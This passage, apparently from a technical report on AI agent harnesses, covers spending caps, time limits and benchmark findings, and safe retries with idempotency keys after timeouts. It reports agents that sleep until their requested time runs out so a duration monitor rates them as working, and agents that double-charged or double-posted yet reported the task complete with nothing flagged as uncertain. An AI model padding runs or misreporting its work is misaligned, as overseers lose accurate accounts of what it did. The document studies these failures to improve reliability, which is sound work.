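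EFFGEN's "circuit breaker", another feature that Srivastava and colleagues list, addresses the same problem by blocking calls to a service for a while after a series of failures. This protects the service as well as the budget, because many agents retrying at once can keep an overloaded server from recovering.

### Spending caps

A spending cap is the last defence against a loop because it works even if every step is different. Spending is also a better measure of waste than the number of steps, because total input tokens, like the size of a log of complete requests, grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. A run of 200 calls therefore uses about four times as many input tokens as a run of 100.

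The harness can calculate the exact cost of a model call only after the call ends, so spending can exceed the cap by the cost of one call, or of several if subagents run at the same time. To avoid this, the harness can reserve the highest possible cost before each call and release the unused part afterwards. It should also stop new work slightly before the cap, leaving enough for the model to report what it has finished. Otherwise the user may spend the money and receive nothing.

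EFFGEN offers a daily budget cap, which limits an organisation's total loss. But if all users share the budget, one looping skill could use it up in the morning and leave everyone else's agents idle for the rest of the day. A smaller cap on each run prevents this, but occasionally stops a large task that was worth the cost.

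## What time limits do to success: Terminal-Bench

A time limit on a whole run stops stuck runs, but it can also stop slow runs that would have finished. In an invented example, 90 of a skill's 100 runs finish within 5 minutes, 6 need up to 20 minutes, and 4 hang forever.

| Limit | Good runs stopped | Hung runs stopped | Time spent on stopped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 4 | 50 minutes |
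| 20 minutes | 0 | 4 | 80 minutes |

The 5-minute limit stopped ten runs, six of which would have succeeded. A 20-minute limit saves all six, but the hung runs take 80 minutes instead of 20, and the slow runs take up to 120 minutes instead of 30. The longer limit therefore uses at most 150 extra minutes, or 25 for each run saved. The extra time is worthwhile if someone would otherwise have to do the work by hand, but not if a retry would probably finish within 5 minutes.

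An operator rarely knows how many stopped runs would have finished. Benchmarks can help because researchers can run the same tasks under different time limits and check the results.

### How Terminal-Bench runs and grades a task

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as building a C compiler or cracking a password-protected archive. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, compare each task to a timed exam. It comes with an instruction, a container holding the necessary files and software, a reference solution known to be correct, a set of tests, and limits on processors, memory and time. An attempt goes as follows:

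1. The agent receives the instruction and starts work in the container.
2. It works until it decides to stop or the time limit expires.
3. The tests run on whatever the agent has left behind.

Because of the third step, a timeout doesn't automatically count as a failure. Of the timed-out attempts that Buchanan and colleagues graded, 11.8% passed. The tests examine the files and programs in the container, regardless of whether the agent had announced that it was done. An agent can produce a correct result and still be checking it, tidying up or waiting for a command to finish when the time runs out.

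In version 2.0, the people who wrote the tasks based the limits on their own use of time, memory and processors, and some limits were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark and found defects in 28 tasks, eight of which had problems with the environment, such as too little memory or time. They released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests had been observed to need.

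Four tasks received a longer time limit. The archive task's only changes were more time and memory, and its pass rate across all agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. Tight limits were a small part of the problem, though. Scores for individual agents moved by up to 12 points between the two versions, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

The 1.5 rule guarantees only that a task is possible. A reference solution runs commands its author has already worked out, but an agent has to find them first and wait for the model to respond between steps. Buchanan and colleagues considered tuning the limits for each task but decided against it because it would take repeated experiments and add another subjective choice.

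### How many failures are timeouts

Even with the repaired tasks, timeouts ended over half of the failed attempts. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. This is a weak comparison of the harnesses because each ran different models. The figures leave out roughly 27% of all attempts, which ended in infrastructure errors such as a crashed sandbox or an interrupted model service.

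A better comparison runs the same model in different harnesses. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's simple baseline harness. At the standard time limits, Codex scored about 20 points higher. When both had up to 32 times as long, the gap nearly disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed. Anyone who tested the two harnesses only at the standard limits would probably have concluded that Terminus-2 made the model less capable.

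The researchers also raised the time limit in stages for six combinations of model and harness, again up to 32 times the original. They measured coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds. Coverage is higher than the success rate a user would experience. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts have a coverage of 97%.

Coverage rose with more time but levelled off before reaching 100%. At the longest limit, hardly any runs timed out except those of the small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause. GLM 5.1 in Claude Code reached high coverage early, while the smaller open models kept improving for longer and levelled off at lower coverage. Longer limits therefore help slow agents catch up, but after a certain point more time only delays failure.

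### How many failures more time prevents

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that longer time limits would prevent far fewer than half of failures, even if timeouts end half of the failed attempts. The researchers ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single harness, with five attempts per task. Each model ran once with the limits on memory and agent time and once without them.

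Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain from removing time limits as roughly 5 to 10 points, but their results for individual models vary more widely. The average gain was 5.6 points, and six of the 13 models gained less than 5. The last column below gives the share of each model's failures that disappeared without the limits.

| Model | Success with limits | Success without limits | Gain in points | Failures prevented |
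|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 | 1% |

Each success rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Still, the two weakest models gained the least, probably because they would have failed most of their tasks however long they worked. Opus 4.6 failed about a third fewer tasks with the limits lifted. Some of this improvement came from the extra memory, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

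Most of the improvement came from five tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that the models solved reliably without them. Five tasks are 5.6% of the benchmark, so going from never solving them to always solving them would add 5.6 points, the same as the average gain. The limits were adequate for most tasks and far too short for a few, so raising every limit by the same factor would be wasteful.

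Buchanan and colleagues repaired all five as part of a set of 28 tasks, but they lengthened the time limit for only one of the five. In version 2.1, agents still pass the other four less than 20% of the time. This is expected when limits are based on the reference solution, because a task can meet the 1.5 rule and still give a real agent too little time.

### Time lost to slow services

An agent's time limit also covers delays that have nothing to do with the agent. Gupta and colleagues identified two from their logs. If the model service can't keep up with all the agents running at once, slow replies and retries use up time the agent could have spent on the task. If several tasks share one machine, they also share its network connection, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs. The researchers report that factors like these can each move scores by 5 to 10 points, although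 they publish separate results only for the time and memory limits.

Sending several commands at once can save time because the agent waits for fewer replies. This helped Gemini and Grok models, but Claude models lost some of the benefit because they spent more time reasoning about each batch.

Skills are exposed to the same delays. In the sample log of the report run, model calls took about 26 of the 35 seconds, waiting for approval took 7 and the script took 2. If the model service were ten times slower, the same run would take about four and a half minutes and fail under a two-minute limit, although neither the skill nor the task had changed. The separate times in the log would show that the model service caused the delay.

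### Longer tasks and newer models

Terminal-Bench tasks end in a pass or a fail, but much real work can always be a little better. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, tested agents on 26 engineering tasks of this kind, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. If *r* is the result, *b* the result of the starting solution and *c* an estimate of the best attainable result, the score is

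(*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*),

cut off at 0% and 100%.

The researchers ran six models at 1/128 of each task's time limit, then kept doubling the time until they reached the full limit. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is under four minutes. Every model scored higher with more time, but the pattern of improvement varied.

| Model | Share of the limit used | Gain from each doubling | Score at the full limit |
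|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly all | About 5 points | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Nearly all | About 5 points | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82–88% | About 2 points, rising to about 10 | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60–75% | About 2 points, rising to about 10 | 41.6% |

The other two models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained only about 11 points over the whole range. The best model depends on the time limit. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, the two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

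A steady gain per doubling means each extra hour adds less than the one before. If every doubling adds 5 points, the rate of gain at a limit of *T* hours is 5/(*T* ln 2) points per hour, which is about 7 at one hour and 0.9 at eight hours.

Even so, in a separate test on five tasks, going from half the time limit to the full limit raised the scores of Opus 5.5 and Sol by about 10 points. The full-length runs still ended 50 points below the ceiling. Cole and colleagues also compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, where the agent submitted whichever of the two results scored higher on its practice cases. The single run scored 5.7 points higher. An operator with a fixed amount of time should probably not divide it between short attempts, at least for work like this.

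However, extra time helps only up to a point. On two of the five tasks, the researchers gave finished runs one more hour, and the score rose by only half a point, which could be chance. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one.

### A limit can change a run that never reaches it

Agents ended 91% of the attempts on the main OWE-Bench leaderboard themselves, usually with time to spare. Cole and colleagues tested whether the time limit still affected such runs by telling Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours, with the same task and tools. No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished in under four hours. Yet Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges when told it had eight hours.

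This is probably because Opus reads the deadline early and plans its work to fit. With a four-hour limit, it often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked on the aircraft for just as long with an eight-hour limit as with a sixteen-hour one.

This complicates the usual way of choosing a limit, which is to look at how long past runs took and set the limit to stop only the longest ones. That method assumes the runs would have gone the same way under the new limit, which is reasonable if the agent doesn't know about the limit. If the prompt or SKILL.md mentions it, the operator should test the new limit with the new wording and compare the quality of the results as well as the number of timeouts.

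### Whether agents can keep time themselves

If agents could predict how long a task would take, an operator could use their predictions to set time limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can do this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, with the original time limits removed. They asked each agent for a forecast, then timed it on the same task in a separate run.

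The forecasts were poor, typically off by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Most were too high, which is the safer direction for a time limit. But 34% of Astra's and 37% of Fable's were too low, so a limit set at the agent's own forecast would have stopped about a third of their runs.

The researchers also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Agents could run past the requested time, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for that task. The researchers counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

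| Agent | Runs on time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | Factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | Factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | Factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed the models' behaviour only slightly, so it depends mainly on the model.

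An agent can also run until its time is up without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on agent tasks. In 11, the agent was still working near the end. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. A monitor that measures only duration would rate all 49 runs as equally good. Re-checking may be worthwhile, but sleeping occupies a machine without getting any work done.

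Requesting more time rarely improved the result. The score was the same at the shortest and longest requested times for nearly two thirds of the tasks, and rose for only about a quarter. By contrast, every model gained from more time in OWE-Bench, probably because the tasks are different. An OWE-Bench solution always has room for improvement, while AgentTime includes many short questions and other tasks that an agent either solves quickly or doesn't solve at all. Most everyday skills are probably closer to the short tasks. For example, another hour doesn't improve the monthly report for Dana once it is correct and sent.

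The results are limited because each agent made only one attempt per combination of task and requested duration, and all the requests used the same wording.

Agents were better at estimating how long they had already worked, but only if the transcript contained timestamps or other clues. Without them, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. The harness has a clock, so it should measure the duration and tell the agent how much time is left if the agent needs to plan.

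### Choosing a limit for a skill

Measured durations are a better basis for a limit than an author's guess or an agent's forecast. If an operator sets the limit at the longest of *n* successful runs, the chance that the next successful run exceeds it is 1/(*n* + 1), as long as conditions stay the same. The chance is 5% with 19 runs and 1% with 99. A skill that runs once a month has only 12 measurements after a year, which makes the chance about 8%, so its limit needs to be longer than its longest run. As with an anomaly detector's baselines, the operator should keep separate durations for each skill hash and model, and include both busy and quiet periods.

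The existing limit can distort the measurements. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the operator began with the 5-minute limit and later looked at the successful runs. All of them would have taken less than 5 minutes, so the limit would appear generous. The log would show the six runs that needed longer only as timeouts, just like the four that hung. The operator can avoid this mistake by starting with a limit that is much too long, as Buchanan and colleagues did in their experiments, and shortening it once the slow runs have had time to finish.

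A timeout is weak evidence that a skill is badly written, because the model service may have been slow, the limit too short, or the work already complete. It is even weaker evidence that the skill is malicious. A script that runs for a long time might be searching the user's files or waiting for an attacker's server, but it might also be downloading a large library. A skill that finishes on time isn't necessarily safe either, since stealing a password can take less than a second. The same caution applies when a sandbox audit reaches its time limit, such as SkillDetonate's 900 seconds.

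The percentages from these benchmarks shouldn't be applied directly to skills, because benchmark tasks are not a sample of what people use skills for. Designers often choose tasks for their difficulty. Cole and colleagues, for instance, rejected tasks that a leading agent did too well on. A company whose skills mostly mail reports and fill in forms would probably see far fewer timeouts than Terminal-Bench does, and a different share of its timed-out runs would probably have succeeded.

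Skills also act on systems outside the agent's machine. A Terminal-Bench attempt that runs out of time leaves its work in the container, where the tests can check it, but the report may already be in Dana's inbox when the report skill runs out of time.

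## What happens after a timeout: the LIMBO experiments

If the report skill times out while mailing Dana, the agent has to decide whether to send the report again without knowing what happened to the first request. The request may have failed before it had any effect, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or the mail server may still be processing it. Resending is right only in the first case. In the other two, Dana gets the report twice. The same mistake with a payment is more serious because it charges a customer twice.

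Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem with LIMBO, a set of simulated services that fail in controlled ways.

### A double charge, second by second

Suppose a skill charges a customer €50 for an invoice. The agent waits at most 30 seconds for a reply, and the payment service is slow. The right-hand column shows the same events with an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with the request so that the service carries out the request at most once.

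| Time | Without a key | With the same key on both attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the charge | The agent sends the charge with the key `inv-204` |
| 30 s | The call times out | The call times out |
| 35 s | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none |
| 36 s | The agent sends the charge again, and the customer pays €50 | The agent sends the charge again with `inv-204`, and the customer pays €50 |
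| 90 s | The first request completes, and the customer pays another €50 | The service reaches the first request, finds `inv-204` in its records and charges nothing |

The agent was careful in both columns. Its check at 35 seconds was also accurate, because no charge existed at that moment.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one charge unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. The proof compares a first request that the network lost, which will never take effect, with one that is still in progress. In both cases, the agent gets a timeout and every check finds nothing.

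To finish the task when the request is lost, the agent must send the charge again at some point, say within *T* seconds of the timeout. Suppose that in the other situation the first request completes more than *T* seconds after the timeout. The agent has received the same information in both situations up to the retry, so it retries in both, and the customer pays twice in the second.

A better model can't solve this problem, because the proof applies to any system that decides from the same observations. An agent that never retries avoids duplicates but leaves the task undone whenever the request was lost. An agent could also ask someone who can look up pending requests inside the service, which would give it information that the proof assumes it lacks.

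Few services publish a limit on how late a request can take effect, but a known limit can help an agent tell whether its request failed. If every request takes effect within Δ seconds of being sent or not at all, and completed requests show up in a check within λ seconds, then an empty result Δ + λ seconds after sending means that the request failed. With a guaranteed limit of two minutes and an up-to-date list, a check at 120 seconds would have found the charge above.

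### What a key guarantees

Li's second result is that a key is enough if the service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Exactly one charge goes through, because the service won't carry out a repeat and the agent doesn't stop before the charge is confirmed. This works whether the first request failed, succeeded or is still in progress.

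Real services attach conditions to retries. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says the payment company saves the first result for each key and rejects a repeat whose details differ from the original. In version 1 of its API, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a repeat after that can create a second charge. Its *Advanced error handling* therefore advises customers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened. If the first request is still running, Stripe can answer a retry with a conflict error. The agent should then wait and resend with the same key, because a new key could start a second charge.

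Version 1 also saves server errors. If a charge ends in an internal error, every retry with that key returns the same error, even though the money may have moved. An agent that keeps retrying until it gets a confirmation would never finish, so it has to look up the charge instead. Version 2 tries to complete the unfinished work when a retry arrives.

Many services don't accept an idempotency key. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common format for the key in web requests, but it was still a draft in October 2026. The ID of an MCP request can't serve as the key, because it changes with every resend.

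### How LIMBO tests an agent

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, payments, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its tasks resemble ordinary office work, such as billing three customers and notifying the finance team. Each instruction ends with a request to perform every action exactly once. In the standard version, only payments and one social platform accept keys. Some searches lag by two or three minutes, and one platform has no way to list posts.

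During a task, LIMBO makes one chosen request fail in one of twelve ways. Four of these are timeouts, in which the request never runs, runs but its reply is lost, runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or runs after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. The agent receives the same message in all four cases. The other faults include misleading server errors, half-finished batches and requests that the network delivers twice. Time is simulated, so an agent can "wait" an hour without holding up the experiment.

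A ledger records every effect, and grading uses it instead of a model's judgement. A run has exactly-once success if the task is complete and no effect happened more often than it should have. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. Most used a minimal harness, but Li also ran some of the models in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and Codex CLI.

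### When agents repeat a write

The table shows how often a run produced a duplicate in the minimal harness. Li classes six of the models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The averages leave out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs.

| What happened to the request | Frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
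| It succeeded, but the agent got a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress at the timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first two rows, a check can reveal the outcome, and the choice of model makes a large difference. The 0.5% figure applies only to timeouts. Even frontier models sometimes took a server error to mean that nothing had happened.

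Checking whether a timed-out request worked before retrying helps agents avoid duplicates in other cases, but it failed when the request was still in progress. For example, Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing a post, listed the recent posts, found nothing and published again. The first post appeared later, and Opus reported the task as complete. Duplicate rates ranged from 25% for Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one published run, Astra asked a human operator instead of posting again.

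Waiting didn't prevent a duplicate in any of the 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending the request. Nearly all of these runs involved a search whose results lagged behind. Suppose an email request times out at 30 seconds and the Sent folder lags by two minutes. The agent waits two minutes and checks the folder at 150 seconds. But the email went out at 90 seconds and won't appear there until 210. The agent counted the lag from the timeout, but it should have counted from when the request took effect, which it didn't know.

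Being able to check could even make duplicates more likely. When a request had taken effect or was about to, the service accepted no key and repeating the write was not harmless, frontier models duplicated 28% of the writes they could check in an up-to-date list, compared with 13% of those they had no way to check. When they could not check, they usually asked LIMBO's operator, who had access to the true outcome and always answered correctly after 15 simulated minutes. Real operators may be slower or less well informed.

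The 74% for double delivery mainly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes lacked protection against repeats, not the agents' skill. The agent receives a normal success message, so nothing prompts it to act, and the rate was almost the same for all eight models. All the percentages apply to runs in which LIMBO caused the fault, so they don't show how often such faults occur in practice.

The instruction to act exactly once also kept duplicate rates down. When Li removed it for six models, the rate rose from 12% to 22% when a check could reveal the outcome, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress. A typical SKILL.md may well lack such an instruction.

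### Keys compared with waiting

To isolate the effect of keys, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that would do harm if repeated accepted a key. Across four models, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, without being taught to.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 432 retries, agents reused the original key while the first request was still in progress, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68% caused a duplicate. Twice the agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. The harness can prevent this by choosing one key for each intended action and overriding any key the model supplies.

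Li also tested a harness that holds back a retry for a fixed time after the first request and then checks. The table shows exactly-once success for requests still in progress, and the average simulated length of a run with random delays.

| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Random delay | Length of run with random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the harness | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
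| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works better than keys when the delay is short and the harness waits long enough, but it works poorly when delays are unpredictable. LIMBO draws its random delays so that each doubling of the waiting time covers only about 13% more of them. Going from half an hour to an hour adds 30 minutes and still leaves some requests in progress. Real delays may follow another pattern, so the exact success rates may not hold for a particular service, but any fixed wait fails when a request outlasts it.

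### Retries that the model never sees

Many client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to contact a service, retry failed requests automatically. Li simulated a library that resends a request up to three times after a timeout or a server error, without adding a key. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. If the first reply got lost, the library repeated the action before the model received any result. The model then got an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

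Automatic retries are safe if the library uses the same key each time, as Stripe's libraries can. But the key normally lasts for only one call to the library. If the model calls the tool again after a timeout, the library may treat this as a new charge and generate a new key. Stripe therefore recommends that a program that retries across separate calls create its own key, save it and send it with every attempt.

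The harness mattered very little. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 35% to 37% of runs had a duplicate in each of the three production harnesses and the minimal one, counting runs in which the request took effect or arrived twice. With keys on every write, the figure was 0% in all four.

### A wrapper that checks before each retry

If a service accepts no keys, the harness can at least require a check before a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper around the agent's tools that does this. After an unclear result, the wrapper looks up whether the intended change exists. The answer can be true, false or unknown, and the wrapper resends the request only if the answer is false. It also attaches a key if the service accepts one.

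The LIMBO experiments tested the method with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

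The comparison favours the wrapper because the ordinary agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The 100% success rate is also compatible with duplicate messages in a fifth of the runs, since the paper's formal definition of success for this task covers the customer's status but not the number of messages. Li tested a similar wrapper with four newer models that were free to check for themselves. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model and stayed the same or fell by one percentage point for the other three.

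In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let the wrapper check but never retry. Duplicates occurred in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the ordinary agent. The success rate was also slightly higher without retries, at about 80% compared with 72% for the full wrapper. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits their view that a retry creates a new opportunity for error.

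Two details of the design would need care in a real harness. The wrapper computes its key from the agent, the action, the content and a block of time. If a harness recomputed the key for each attempt and used one-minute blocks, a retry 36 seconds later would get a different key 60% of the time. The published algorithm also returns "failure" when its checks remain inconclusive, so an agent may well retry an action that could still take effect.

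Telling the model about a safety check can backfire too. Li tried a more elaborate wrapper that announced it would check before any identical retry. With it, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in only 3% of runs with a request in progress, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's check couldn't detect unfinished requests any better than the model's own check.

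### How the description of a key changes behaviour

Even when a service honours keys, the model may pick the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a model a description of a timeout and asks for a single decision. It treats a retry as justified only if it carries the original valid key, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A retry that meets neither condition doesn't count as a good decision, even if it happens to turn out well.

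In the main experiment, the prompt gave the original key and explained exactly how the service used it. Some versions also mentioned a second key, which offered no protection. Only the description of this second key changed. The table shows the decisions of GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Description of the second key | Used the original key | Used the wrong key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
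| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

With three more phrasings of each kind, Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the second key a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the prompt described it neutrally. The explicit warning in the last row stopped Luna from using wrong keys but also made it abandon safe retries, which a count of duplicates alone would not have shown.

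GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the original key in all 40 decisions for every description in the table, so the effect may be limited to certain models. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, and the experiments covered only four tasks, with phrasings that the researchers chose. However, a key from another operation could easily appear in an earlier tool result in an agent's context, which is another reason for the harness to attach the key.

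### When a late request undoes newer work

Repeating an action without a key can cause errors even if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice in a row has the same result as doing it once. Setting a customer's credit limit to €10 is one example. Suppose the first request is delayed, a retry sets the limit to €10, and the agent then raises it to €20. When the delayed request runs, the limit drops back to €10.

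Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, reproduced this problem with real MCP tools, including a file-writing tool that its developers had marked as idempotent. An old write of `AO` paused partway, a retry completed, and the agent then wrote the longer text `B-EXPANDED`. When the old write resumed, it left a mixture of the two texts, `AOEXPANDED`, in the file. Six of nine runs without protection ended with the wrong content. Li chose the timing to provoke the fault, so these results don't show how common it is.

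Waiting for the first request to end before starting new work on the same file prevents the damage, but this works only if the reply to that request eventually arrives. In nine workflows where the reply never came, a rule that always waited completed none. Always retrying completed all nine, but three of them wrongly. A third rule, which allowed a retry only if a late copy of the first request could do no harm, completed six correctly and left three unresolved.

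### What to log for every write

The agent's own account is a poor record of what happened. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in LIMBO's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, so someone who read only the final message would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

An investigator needs a few fields for each write attempt beyond the general ones in the report run's sample log. The values below are for the charge with a key from the start of this section.

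| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | `charge-204` | `charge-204` |
| Idempotency key | `inv-204` | `inv-204` |
| Attempt number | 1 | 2 |
| Sent by | Model's tool call | Model's tool call |
| Time sent | 0 s | 36 s |
| Time of timeout | 30 s | None |
| Result of check | Nothing found at 35 s | No check |
| Outcome | Unknown | Confirmed at 37 s |

**The intended action and the key** need separate fields because an agent can change the key between attempts. If two attempts at one action have different keys, the action may be carried out twice. The action's identifier also distinguishes a retry from a second charge that the user wanted. Stripe advises against putting email addresses or other personal details in keys, which is sensible for anything that is logged.

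Logging the attempt number and the sender shows when a client library has retried a request, which the model's tool calls don't show. The harness should save the key and the attempt number before it sends the request, because a crash between sending and saving could leave a charge with no record of its key. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, likewise requires the identity of each attempt to survive a crash.

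Any known limit on a request's duration is counted from the time the request was sent, while the time of the timeout shows only when the agent stopped waiting. The time of any later check should also be recorded, along with any documented lag in the source being checked. If a list lags by two minutes, finding nothing in it at 35 seconds doesn't show whether a request sent at 0 seconds went through.

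The outcome of a timed-out request needs an explicit "unknown" state, because recording it as a failure invites a retry and recording it as a success may hide unfinished work. If a later check finds no result, the state should stay "unknown" unless the limit on the request's duration has passed. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), the outcome of a request to an outside service may never become known unless the service offers something like a status query or a safe way to repeat the request. Undoing the action is also risky while its outcome is unknown, since there may be nothing to undo.

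An agent can continue with independent steps while the outcome of an action is unknown. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models advice from a planner that chose between checking, waiting, retrying and continuing with independent steps. With this advice, the agents finished in a way that the available evidence could confirm in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 without it. The planner had a full list of the delays and failures that could occur, which a real service wouldn't provide.

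In the example, the first attempt can safely stay "unknown" because it has the same key as the confirmed one. Without a key, the confirmation at 37 seconds would apply only to the second attempt, and the first could still charge the customer at 90 seconds, after the agent has given its final answer. The harness or a separate program should search the log for confirmed actions that have an earlier unknown attempt without a key, and check them again later. It would find the second €50 charge and could alert someone to refund it.
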